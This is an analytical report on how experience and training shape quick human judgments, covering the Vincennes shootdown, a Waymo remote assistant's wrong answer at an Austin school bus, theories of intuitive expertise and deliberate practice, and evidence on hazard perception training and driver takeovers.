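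Both errors could instead be explained by the equipment. The military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the identification equipment set to the airport's range after the airliner moved away. The ship's displays gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare readings during a battle. The computer system had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a distant aircraft. Some later analysts argue that this second aircraft was descending, and that someone who asked about the old number received accurate information about that aircraft instead of the airliner. If so, the crew's expectations may not have distorted the altitude at all.

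Other causes were organisational. The captain had pursued the gunboats, so he was managing a surface battle during the airliner's seven-minute flight. Information about civil flights was hard to use in the ship's control room, and a sailor who checked the timetable missed the airliner's flight. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, but he was not fighting gunboats.

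The crew misidentified the aircraft, but it is still disputed how much of the error came from their expectations and how much from bad data. The case does not show that less experienced people would have done better.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a more recent error by a remote assistant (case HWY26FH007). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the agency's preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

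The Waymo car asked a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four other vehicles had passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped, and another followed it through, but there were no collisions.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) has a headline that goes further than the NTSB's preliminary account, which reports that the remote assistant's answer was wrong but does not determine the probable cause. The account does not include the assistant's experience, what the video showed or how long the assistant looked at it. The assistant may have misrecognised the scene, perhaps because other cars were driving past the bus as if its signals were off. But three of those cars used the lane between the Waymo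 car and the bus, and may have blocked the view. The question covered both whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and the answer does not show which part the assistant got wrong. The assistant could also have selected the wrong reply by accident. For now, it is known only that a remote assistant gave wrong information, and calling this expert misrecognition would be a guess.

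This case also doesn't explain Waymo's other problems with school buses. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had begun examining the automated system in October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* cites an earlier incident in Atlanta. Waymo recalled the software that December. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, reports that the query will assess whether the fix was adequate, so opening it is not a finding that the fix failed.

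The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. When the investigation opened, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months.

### Remedies and the time they take

The quickest remedy is for operators to say what they expect to see next. Before sending the car round the lorry, the assistant could say, "If this is a delivery, the cab should be empty." This takes two or three seconds, and making the prediction first makes a driver in the cab harder to explain away. There is little direct evidence that this works. The laundry chute fire shows that a failed expectation can correct a mistake, but it is one officer's story, and nobody had told him to state his expectations.

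Looking for cues that contradict a first impression takes longer, and the chess results suggest that simply telling people to look again helps little. Players in the second experiment who failed to find the best move had typically spent 9 to 22 seconds looking for something better. An instruction to check one particular place, such as the lorry's cab, might work better because it moves the eyes away from features linked to the first idea, but these experiments did not test that. An assistant can usually spare ten seconds when the car is stationary, but a driver taking over at 30 mph would travel about 134 metres in that time.

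Training with look-alike cases takes hours beforehand but need not add time at a takeover. In an earlier chess experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, which Bilalić and colleagues describe, 10 of 12 players missed two short wins in a position that also contained smothered mate. Half the players then practised one of the short wins and half practised the other. When they saw the position again, each group found the win it had practised but missed the other. Training that always contrasts deliveries with hidden pedestrians might likewise leave an assistant unprepared for a lorry that has stopped at a temporary traffic light.

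Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues (1997) found in *Expertise in the management of bushfires* that visual aids in training helped people learn how the influences on a fire combine. They also proposed a computer display that would make the critical influences more noticeable. The display might also save time, since operators would not have to remember to look for those influences.

A second opinion is the slowest remedy during the task, because another person has to understand the scene too. It also helps less if both people are likely to make the same mistake. In the first chess experiment, two masters working independently would have had about a 33% chance that at least one found the short win, compared with 18% for one master. No candidate master found it, so a pair of them would also have had no chance, if that small group is typical. To keep the opinions independent, the second person should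 answer before hearing the first person's answer.

In Austin, the remote assistant was already giving a second opinion. The car had stopped correctly, and the assistant's answer made the outcome worse. A rule requiring two people to agree before a car passes a possible school bus might have prevented this, though it would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer.

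## When experience produces reliable judgment

The fire captain who ordered his crew out of a strangely quiet room was right to trust a feeling he could not explain, but a remote assistant who mistakes a lorry giving way for one making a delivery may feel just as sure. An employer would like to know beforehand whose quick judgments to trust. Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to answer this in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Klein had built the recognition-primed decision model on the successes of fire officers, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgments were often wrong. They expected to disagree about many things but found that they mostly agreed.

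### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, and that memory supplies the answer.
2. The answer can be reliable only if the cue has high cue validity, meaning that it reliably goes with the state or outcome people take it to indicate.
3. People have to learn which cues are valid, which takes prolonged practice with quick and unequivocal feedback.
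4. Skilled intuition therefore develops only where there are valid cues and the person has had enough of this practice.

A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, which a fire officer can learn to recognise. Traders probably have no similar cues to learn, because a share price already reflects any public information that could predict it. Even valid cues can leave a lot of uncertainty. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands, but they get better with practice at spotting favourable bets.

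The third premise needs some qualification, because people can also learn cues from each other. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, but who at first could not say how they knew. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular cases. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the cues to train new nurses.

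The theory can also become circular. Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein attributed this to the environment, which they consider too complex to forecast. They may be right, but if the experts' failure is the only evidence that valid cues are missing, no failure could count against the theory.

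Statistical models provide a partly independent test of whether the information available to human judges was useful, because a model that predicts outcomes from the same information shows that it was. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which models beat human judges in 63 studies, did about as well in 65 and did worse in eight. They attribute the models' advantage to weak cues, which people have trouble detecting and apply inconsistently. In one of their examples, a researcher modeled how each of 29 clinicians weighed the results of a personality test. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because the models applied the same weights every time.

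Strong cues and plenty of practice seem necessary for skilled intuition, but they may not be enough. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, yet they often gave too much weight to a player's appearance.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and watched them in field tests. He felt sure he knew each candidate and how well that person would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

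According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than on how good it is. The stopped lorry fits the idea of a delivery so well that an assistant who thinks of no other explanation has no reason to feel less sure. People also can't tell from the feeling itself whether an intuition comes from long experience or a rough guess.

The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, typically refuse to judge matters outside their field. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people learn where their expertise ends from clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. If so, confidence is most informative in jobs that provide good feedback, and an employer would have to check the quality of that feedback before relying on a worker's confidence.

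### Expert in part of a job

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had reached opposite views of experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive researchers had studied fields such as physics, where the material stays the same.

In the evidence he reviewed, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors performed well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Feedback may explain part of the difference. A grain inspector can have a sample tested, but an admissions officer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

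Shanteau also thought that experts do better when the things they judge do not change while they examine them. Traffic changes constantly and depends on what people decide to do, so by this criterion driving seems a poor setting for reliable judgment. But test pilots also work in changing conditions, and drivers usually predict only the next few seconds and then see what happened.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in professional work. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Similarly, a remote assistant might reliably recognise roadworks but be no better than a novice at reading a police officer's hand signals. The assistant may not notice the difference in skill,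 because both tasks appear on the same screen and feel like the same job.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked ones, where it is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) describes his example of a kind environment, that of a meteorologist who knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data, and can soon compare her forecast with the actual weather.

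His best-known example of a wicked learning environment is a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, and many fell ill because he had infected them. He had plenty of cases and learned the outcome of each, but his own actions had produced the evidence for his predictions.

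People can also learn from a biased selection of cases. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) quotes a later paper on Hogarth's idea, which distinguishes the setting where people acquire information from the one where they use it. For example, an operator may learn only from complaints but have to make decisions about every case, including the many that nobody complains about.

### Two operators with 1,000 cases each

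In this invented example, Ruth and Colin each answer 1,000 requests from delivery robots that need to pass behind a parked van. The van's reversing light is on in 200 cases, and 180 of those vans then roll back into the robot's path. Only 16 of the other 800 vans do. The light is a highly valid cue, so the operator should tell the robot to wait whenever the light is on.

After each answer, Ruth sees a short clip of what the van did, even if she told the robot to wait. Within 100 requests, she has seen about 20 vans with the light on, and about 18 of them have rolled back. She learns to look for the light first.

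Colin learns how his decisions turned out only when someone complains. One wait in ten makes a delivery late enough for the customer to complain, whether or not the wait was necessary. If he sends a robot behind a van that then reverses, the van or the robot usually stops in time, and only one driver in 90 complains. Over 200 reversing lights, he would therefore get about 20 complaints if he always waited and about two if he always sent the robot. He could send 20 robots behind vans with the light on and still have an 82% chance of getting no complaints.

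By the end of his 1,000 cases, Colin has learned to send the robot every time. The table shows what would happen if each operator then handled another 1,000 requests with the same mix of vans.

| | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary waits | 20 | 0 |
| Robots sent into the path of a reversing van | 16 | 196 |
| Complaints expected | 20 | 2 |

Colin is also faster, because he answers as soon as he sees a van, without looking for the light. When the light is on, he is wrong nine times out of ten. A manager who looked only at speed and complaints would think Colin was the better operator. Colin would have good reason to agree, and more experience of this kind would only make him more certain.

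### How much practice explains

Colin and Ruth had the same amount of practice, so the number of cases alone is a poor measure of their skill. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much skill in general depends on the amount of practice.

In 1993, Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published a study of violinists at a music academy. The best violinists estimated that they had practised alone for an average of more than 10,000 hours by age 20, compared with about 7,800 for good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished group. The researchers called this deliberate practice and argued that it largely accounts for differences in performance. Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the study with a double-blind procedure in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* and did not replicate its core finding.

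*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants and counted any structured activity designed to improve performance as deliberate practice. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the corrected results. Deliberate practice explained 14% of the variance in performance between people. It explained 24% in games, 23% in music and 20% in sports, but only 5% in education and 1% in the professions.

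These percentages describe differences between people, so they do not mean that practice contributes only 14% of a person's skill. Hambrick and colleagues point out that everyone may need practice to improve, yet the people who have practised most may not be the best. In one study, chess players reported from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice before they became masters. All of them had practised a great deal, but their hours would have been a poor guide to who was stronger.

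The result for professions is also very uncertain, because it comes from seven effect sizes and 321 people. The original analysis found an average correlation of 0.05 between practice and performance, with a p-value of 0.62. This implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.25, so practice at work could have no relationship with performance or a modest one.

The 2014 analysis also found that practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. The analysis defined predictability by how much the situation can change while a person acts and how many actions are possible, not by whether the situation offers valid cues. A busy street, for example, can change quickly and still offer valid cues, so the finding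 supports Kahneman and Klein less directly than it seems to.

Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, replied that most of this was not deliberate practice. He gave five criteria: the learner must have a clear goal, be able to do the task alone, get immediate feedback that helps to correct mistakes, be able to repeat the same or similar tasks, and receive individual guidance from a teacher. The 2014 analysis had included attending lectures, watching sport on television and flying aeroplanes, which do not meet all five.

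Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reanalysed the data using only studies that met stricter criteria. Practice then explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. The correction is

corrected r = r / √(a × b)

where r is the observed correlation between practice and performance, a is the reliability of people's practice estimates, and b is the reliability of the performance measure. With r = 0.54, a = 0.60 and b = 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.78, and its square is 0.61. Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson had previously put the reliability of practice estimates at about 0.7 to 0.8. With 0.80 instead of 0.60, practice explains 46%.

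They also accuse Ericsson of changing his standard of evidence. He had rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the 2014 analysis, including some of his own that he had earlier cited in support of deliberate practice. In Ericsson and Harwell's reanalysis, practice guided by a teacher was not significantly more strongly correlated with performance than practice without one (0.56 against 0.51). With only 14 studies, that comparison cannot rule out a benefit from teachers.

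Ericsson's definition helps describe good training, but it is hard to test if researchers can decide afterwards which studies meet it. Neither set of percentages shows how much a given person would improve with more practice, because people who do well may also choose to practise more.

For working operators, the kind of practice probably matters more than the exact percentage. Ericsson and Harwell use the term "naïve practice" for simply doing one's job, which describes most of Colin's experience. Even proper instruction cannot make up for a lack of valid cues. Ericsson gives the example of a motivated student who practises reading Tarot cards with an experienced teacher but is very unlikely to get better at predicting anyone's future.

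### Four questions about any job

Anyone deciding how far to trust experience in a particular job can ask whether the cues are valid, whether operators see many varied cases, and whether they learn the outcomes.

To check the cues, an employer could test whether a simple rule predicts the outcomes of past cases from what was on the operator's screen. If the rule fails, it may have left out valid cues.

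The case count should include only the situations that matter. If one request in 500 involves a hidden pedestrian, operators who have each answered 1,000 requests will have met an average of two such cases, and about one operator in seven will have met none.

An operator who has seen a thousand vans on the same quiet street may have learned little about judging a lorry at a junction. Operators can learn from varied cases which cues still work elsewhere. How much varied practice helps with unexpected events is a separate question.

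Finally, operators need to learn how their ordinary answers turned out, as well as the ones that caused trouble, while they still remember what they saw. This is a particular concern in remote work if an assistant moves to another vehicle straight after answering. A manager can review a random sample instead of every answer. If Colin's manager had checked 50 of his later answers this way, about ten would have shown a van reversing into a robot's path.

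## What hazard perception training teaches drivers

Ordinary driving teaches people little about latent hazards, because failing to check for one usually has no consequences. A new driver may pass a hundred parked lorries without once looking for a pedestrian hidden in front of one. This driver gets plenty of practice but almost no useful feedback. Designers of hazard perception training try to make up for this by showing trainees many dangerous situations in a short time and telling them straight away what they missed.

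### What trainees do

Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT) is a computer program that researchers at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst developed for new drivers. *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) describes a version with nine scenarios. In one, the trainee approaches a pedestrian crossing on a four-lane road, and cars in the left lane hide part of the crossing.

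The program first shows a plan view (a drawing of the road from above) and explains the danger. The trainee then sees a series of photographs taken from the driver's seat and clicks wherever they would look. The correct place is the area in front of the first car, where someone could be crossing out of sight. After a wrong answer, the program repeats the plan view and photographs. After a second wrong answer, a red oval marks the place and a short text explains why it matters. The training part took about eight minutes on average.

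According to *Latent Hazard Anticipation in Young Drivers*, a meta-analysis of training studies, hazard perception courses are designed so that trainees make a mistake, see how to correct it, and then get a chance to master the skill.

Photographs can show where a pedestrian might be, but trainees need video to see how a situation develops. In video prediction, the trainee watches traffic until the clip stops and then says what will happen next. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026) describes an online course of six weekly half-hour sessions in which Horswill, Hill and colleagues used this exercise. Trainees also worked out why filmed crashes had happened, compared their responses with those of expert drivers, and practised during their own driving.

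The course also included expert commentary, in which an experienced driver talked through a video. The expert might explain that a van blocking the view on the left is a reason to slow down. The commentary tells learners why a driver slows down, which they can't see from the passenger seat.

A simulator lets trainees act on what they notice and make mistakes that would be unsafe to allow on a real road. In the Danish study *Driver training in a simulator*, Abele and Møller (2018) had young drivers complete a simulated drive, watch a video with an expert's commentary, and then watch a replay of their own drive. Someone who passes a parked van too fast in a simulator may hit a pedestrian who steps out, and can then see in the replay how early the clues were visible.

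### What a fast button press can mean

Most hazard perception tests show filmed or animated traffic, and people click or press a button when they notice a hazard developing. In the British licensing test, a response at the start of a set period earns 5 points, later responses within it earn fewer, and responses outside it earn none.

Drivers may press the button early because they understood the scene early, or because they have a low threshold for calling something a hazard. Suppose two drivers notice a man walking towards the kerb at the same moment, and both think there is a one in five chance that he will step out. One considers that enough to press the button, while the other waits until the man's foot leaves the pavement and gets a lower score, although both understood the scene equally well. Raftery and Wundersitz cite several studies in which people who rated clips as less risky also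 responded to them more slowly. Experienced drivers tend to rate clips as more hazardous than novices do, so some of their advantage in response time may come from a lower threshold.

Training could lower the threshold without making anyone better at telling hazards from ordinary traffic. In this invented example, a trainee watches 100 clips in which a hazard develops and 100 in which nothing happens. Before the course, she presses the button in 60 of the hazardous clips and 10 of the harmless ones. Afterwards, she presses it in 85 and 31. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to respond, and measures the ability by

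d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of hazardous clips in which she pressed, F is the share of harmless clips in which she pressed, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ is about 1.53 both before and after the course. She detected 25 more hazards only because she had become readier to press.

A lower threshold for responding to possible hazards may still make a novice safer, because a driver who slows down for more parked vans has more time to stop, but it doesn't mean the driver understands the scene sooner. Researchers can check for a lower threshold by including clips in which no hazard develops, though false alarms within a clip are harder to score. *Hazard Perception in Driving* (Cao, Samuel and colleagues, 2022) points out that almost everything in a traffic scene is a non-hazard, so there is no obvious total to divide by when calculating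 a false alarm rate.

In a "what happens next?" test, the screen goes black at about the time the hazard first becomes identifiable. People then describe what will happen or choose from several answers, so they do not have to decide when to press. Experienced drivers have beaten novices on several such tests. According to Raftery and Wundersitz, they did not when researchers froze the picture instead of hiding it, perhaps because novices then had time to search for the clues. These tests measure projection fairly directly but, like SAGAT, do not show how soon people reached it.

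Two experiments used the same clips to compare prediction tests with response-time tests, in which drivers press a button when they see a hazard, and gave different results. Ventsislavova and colleagues (2019) tested drivers in Spain, China and the UK, and found that experienced drivers did better on the prediction test but not on the response-time test. Crundall and colleagues (2021) found that experienced British drivers did better on both, with a larger difference on the response-time test. They suggest that prediction tests may suit less obvious hazards, while response-time tests suit others.

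Makers of hazard perception tests often try out a large set of clips and keep those on which experienced drivers do better than novices. The finished test then separates the two groups partly because of how the clips were chosen, which makes the difference weaker evidence that the test is valid. Testing a new group of drivers, or linking scores to something outside the test such as crashes, provides a better check.

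Recording whether drivers glance at latent hazards requires no button press, so a readiness to press cannot inflate the score. Cao and colleagues recommend that drivers also name the hazard aloud, to confirm that they noticed it.

### From the training screen to the road

Training improves scores on these tests by a substantial amount. Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education*, reviewed 57 papers, including 42 studies of drivers, and found an average effect on drivers' hazard perception of g = 0.78. In a simple comparison of two groups,

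g = (trained group's mean − untrained group's mean) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of this size puts the average trained driver ahead of about 78% of untrained ones. But the studies varied considerably in their methods and measures, so the average is a poor guide to what one particular course will achieve. The researchers recommend methods that actively engage trainees.

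Earlier British research by TRL, a transport research organisation, found that trained learners scored about as well as experienced drivers. Isler, Starkey and Williamson found in *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers* that commentary training helped young drivers identify hazards while doing a second task.

Some of the improvement in training studies may come from taking the test twice. In a 2021 experiment by Horswill and colleagues, untrained university students responded a median of 0.12 seconds faster when retested an hour later. The trained students improved more, and that difference is better evidence of learning than their improvement alone.

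RAPT's built-in test has the same problem. In the version that Thomas and colleagues studied, 2,541 trainees identified an average of 2.0 of the nine hazards before training and 6.8 afterwards. In one scenario, a car turning left hid the oncoming traffic behind it, and the share of trainees who clicked in the right place rose from 6% to 82%. But both tests and the training used the same photographs, and the untrained drivers took only the first test. Trainees could have done much better just by remembering the nine places to click.

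Other experiments provide better evidence of transfer of training, the effect of practice in one task or setting on performance in another. Thomas and colleagues summarise earlier RAPT studies that recorded where drivers looked. In a simulator, trained drivers looked at the critical area 77% of the time and untrained drivers 40%. On real roads, the figures were 64% and 37%. Training helped in scenarios both similar to and different from the trained ones, so the drivers had learned more than where to look in the scenarios they practised. The effect appeared immediately after training and a week later.

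The groups differed by about 37 percentage points in the simulator and 27 on the road. The hazards in the two settings may not have been equally hard, so the smaller difference on the road doesn't show that training helps less in real traffic. The road studies were also small, and each driver wore an eye-tracking camera and had a researcher in the car. These studies show that trained drivers can use the skill on a real road, but not how often they use it when they are not being observed.

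Abele and Møller found that their simulator training helped most with hidden pedestrians, the more difficult hazards in their study. This suggests that trainees learned to look for clues in the surroundings instead of just responding faster to people in view. However, the test was another simulated drive, so the result does not show that the training carries over to real roads.

In a randomised trial of the six-week online course, Horswill and colleagues (2022) recorded everyday driving by fitting dashcams with motion sensors to participants' own cars for a month before the course and two months after it. Trained drivers braked hard less often and spent less time speeding than an untrained group. They may have braked hard less often because they noticed hazards earlier, or because they were driving more slowly. The course used footage of real crashes, which could make people more cautious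 without improving their ability to predict hazards. The trial is therefore good evidence that the course changed how people drove, but weaker evidence that it did so by improving hazard perception.

### Crashes after RAPT training

Thomas and colleagues tested whether RAPT reduces crashes. In 2011, they recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 at six licensing offices in California, just after the drivers had passed their road test. Each office gave the full RAPT program one week and only its first test the next, so whether drivers received training depended on the week they visited. Assignment was not quite random, but the groups were similar in sex, age, area and first test score. The researchers followed the drivers' crash records for 12 months. They kept people who dropped out of the training in the analysis, so that the results would not look better only because less committed trainees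 had left.

Trained drivers had 8.2 crashes per 100 drivers and untrained drivers had 8.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the crash counts runs from about 24% fewer crashes among trained drivers to 11% more. The trial therefore does not show that RAPT reduces crashes overall, but a worthwhile reduction remains possible.

The researchers had also planned to compare male and female drivers. Trained males had an estimated 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained males (interval about 5% to 42% fewer in the analysis of males alone). Trained females had 10.7% more crashes than untrained females, but the interval ran from about 16% fewer to 46% more, so this is not good evidence that training harmed them. The table shows crashes per 100 drivers at each age.

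| Age | Untrained males | Trained males | Untrained females | Trained females |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| 17 | 12.9 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 18 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

The evidence for a difference between the sexes is weak. The most relevant test, of whether training affected males and females differently, gave a p-value of 0.047 in the researchers' preferred analysis, and 0.032 and 0.058 in two others that adjusted for different combinations of factors. The researchers also looked at age, traffic violations and the time to a driver's first crash, which made it more likely that at least one comparison would appear significant by chance. Training had no clear effect on violations or on the time to the first crash. The apparent benefit also came entirely from males aged 17 and 18, while 16-year-old males crashed slightly more often after training.

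Untrained males crashed more often than untrained females, so if the difference is real, it may be because training had more crashes to prevent among males. Thomas and colleagues also suggest that males may learn more from computer-based training, but both sexes improved by about 4.8 hazards on the program's own test.

That test is a poor guide to safety. Neither the scores nor the improvement after training was related to crashes, and males scored higher than females before training despite crashing more often. Thomas and colleagues note that experienced drivers often do no better than novices on tests that use mouse clicks, even though their eye movements on the road show better hazard perception. The trial does not show how RAPT prevented crashes among males, if it did.

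Roberts and colleagues (2021) reported that RAPT was associated with fewer crashes among drivers from poorer areas but made no difference in richer ones. They seem to have studied largely the same Californian drivers, so this is another subgroup comparison rather than independent confirmation.

Crashes are too rare for a trial of this size to show a modest benefit. At a baseline of 8.9 crashes per 100 drivers a year, researchers would need roughly 17,000 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. The California trial had about 2,600 in each group. Many crashes, such as those where another car hits the driver's from behind, also have nothing to do with the driver's hazard perception, which makes any benefit harder to detect.

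### Crashes and licensing tests

A licensing test could reduce crashes even if no particular course does, because it gives learners and instructors a reason to practise hazard perception. Britain introduced its test during the Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, a six-year study of new drivers, so researchers could compare people who got their licences before and after the change. Raftery and Wundersitz report results for crashes that did not involve low-speed manoeuvres and for which the driver accepted some blame. Drivers who had passed the test had 3% fewer of these crashes in their first year, after adjustment for age, sex, experience and amount of driving. Among drivers who took the test, those with the highest scores had 4.5% fewer than those with the lowest passing scores.

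These differences are small for this kind of study. Drivers reported their own crashes, and only about half replied to the first questionnaire. Roads, cars and the rest of driver training could also have changed between the earlier and later groups. The comparison is useful because it covers a whole licensing system, but it cannot separate the effect of better hazard perception from that of any other changes.

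The test may also help by keeping weaker learners supervised for longer. Raftery and Wundersitz think this is its most likely benefit, because new drivers' crash risk is highest in the first three to six months of driving alone. A learner who fails and waits another two months may become safer through ordinary practice, without learning anything from the test.

An Australian study links test results with crashes more clearly but provides less evidence about training. *Attempts at the Practical On-Road Driving Test and the Hazard Perception Test (2011)* followed 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 in New South Wales, using official test records and police crash reports. According to Raftery and Wundersitz, drivers who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice were 1.83 times as likely to crash as those who passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.63). Among males, the risk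 was 2.5 times as high, while females who had failed repeatedly showed no increase.

Repeated failure therefore helps identify risky drivers, at least among males, but improving their scores would not necessarily make them safer. They may have failed because they take more risks or had trouble understanding the instructions, and training in where to look would not solve either problem. In Queensland, Horswill and colleagues (2015) also found that people with worse scores reported more crashes over the following year. The researchers calculated the pass mark that best separated drivers who crashed from those who did not, and people below it were 25% more likely to crash. Choosing the mark after seeing the crash data probably makes the test look somewhat better at predicting crashes than it would be with a new group of drivers.

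### How long the gains last

The best-supported benefit of RAPT is that drivers look at latent hazards more often for at least a week after training, even when the hazards are unlike those in the training. A week is short for a new driver, who may not meet a pedestrian hidden by a lorry until months later. Thomas and colleagues also cite Chapman, Underwood and Roberts (2002), who studied a different course and found that its effect on drivers' scanning faded with time.

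Longer courses may have longer effects. The changes in braking and speeding after the six-week online course were still present an average of eight weeks after it ended. *Further down the road* (Horswill, Hill and colleagues, 2023) also reports a lasting effect of an online course on novices' hazard perception. The course gave trainees about three hours of varied exercises and practice in their own cars, while RAPT gave eight minutes of training. No trial has compared the two directly, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

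Recent reviews agree more on whether training improves drivers' skills than on whether it makes them safer. *Driving Education Advancements of Novice Drivers*, which covers 29 studies from 2000 to 2024, concludes that RAPT and simulators improve hazard anticipation and attention. Raftery and Wundersitz accept that training improves test performance, but find limited evidence that it reduces crashes. They warn that sending learners who fail a licensing test to a training course could be counterproductive if the course helps them pass without making them safer.

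A licensing authority could reduce that risk by retesting trainees several months later on new hazards, in clips unlike the course material. Including some clips in which nothing happens would show whether trainees had learned to recognise danger or only to press the button sooner.

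## Whether experience and training speed up takeovers

Drivers who are good at hazard perception should find a takeover easier because they know where a pedestrian could be hidden. After the warning, they should look there and understand the scene sooner. This should also let them take control sooner, although a driver who sees that nothing is urgent may wait. Most experiments have tested only one of these steps.

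### Middle-aged drivers and latent hazards

Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, compared the two groups most directly. They repeated, with middle-aged drivers, the simulator experiment in which young drivers had seemed to need 8 seconds to regain situation awareness. As before, drivers received an alert to take control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. The researchers compared the share of hazards these drivers anticipated with the share anticipated by people who drove manually throughout.

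The middle-aged drivers anticipated more hazards overall than the younger ones, and they needed less time after the alert to reach the level expected of manual drivers. This supports the theory, because the study measured what drivers looked for rather than how fast they moved their hands.

The comparison has several weaknesses. *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness* (2016), a companion abstract by the same researchers, notes that the 8-second figure came from people aged 18 to 22. The two groups therefore differed by decades in age as well as in experience, and middle-aged people may be more cautious. The groups also took part in separate experiments. If both had to reach the same standard, the middle-aged drivers could reach it sooner because they spot more hazards at every lead time, even if they recovered no faster from the automation.

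The 8-second figure is uncertain. In *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control*, Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020) had 21 young drivers play solitaire on a tablet, read, hold a mock phone conversation or do nothing while the car drove itself, then warned them 6 seconds before each hazard. The drivers anticipated hazards about as well after the tasks as after doing nothing, and the researchers concluded that 6 seconds was enough.

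That conclusion goes too far, because nobody in the experiment drove manually throughout. The drivers who had been doing nothing were also taking over from automation, and 6 seconds may have been too short for them too. With only 21 people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the tasks did no harm. But if young drivers can recover in 6 seconds under some conditions, experience can give drivers less of an advantage.

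Other studies have found no advantage. *Exploring Transitional Automation with New and Old Drivers* (2016) compared new drivers, adults and seniors in a simulator after they had watched a film, read a story or supervised the car, and found no significant differences in how the groups drove. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments and found no consistent effect of age on takeover time. Six of these experiments compared age groups directly. In four of the six, the younger group's mean age was 26 or less and the older group's was 67 or more.

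These results are compatible with those of Wright and colleagues. Reactions usually slow with age, which could cancel out any benefit of experience, and middle-aged drivers' reactions have slowed less than those of 70-year-olds. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a driver can anticipate more hazards than a novice but take just as long to put their hands on the wheel. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies record years of driving experience separately from age, which would help to distinguish their effects.

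### The second takeover is faster than the first

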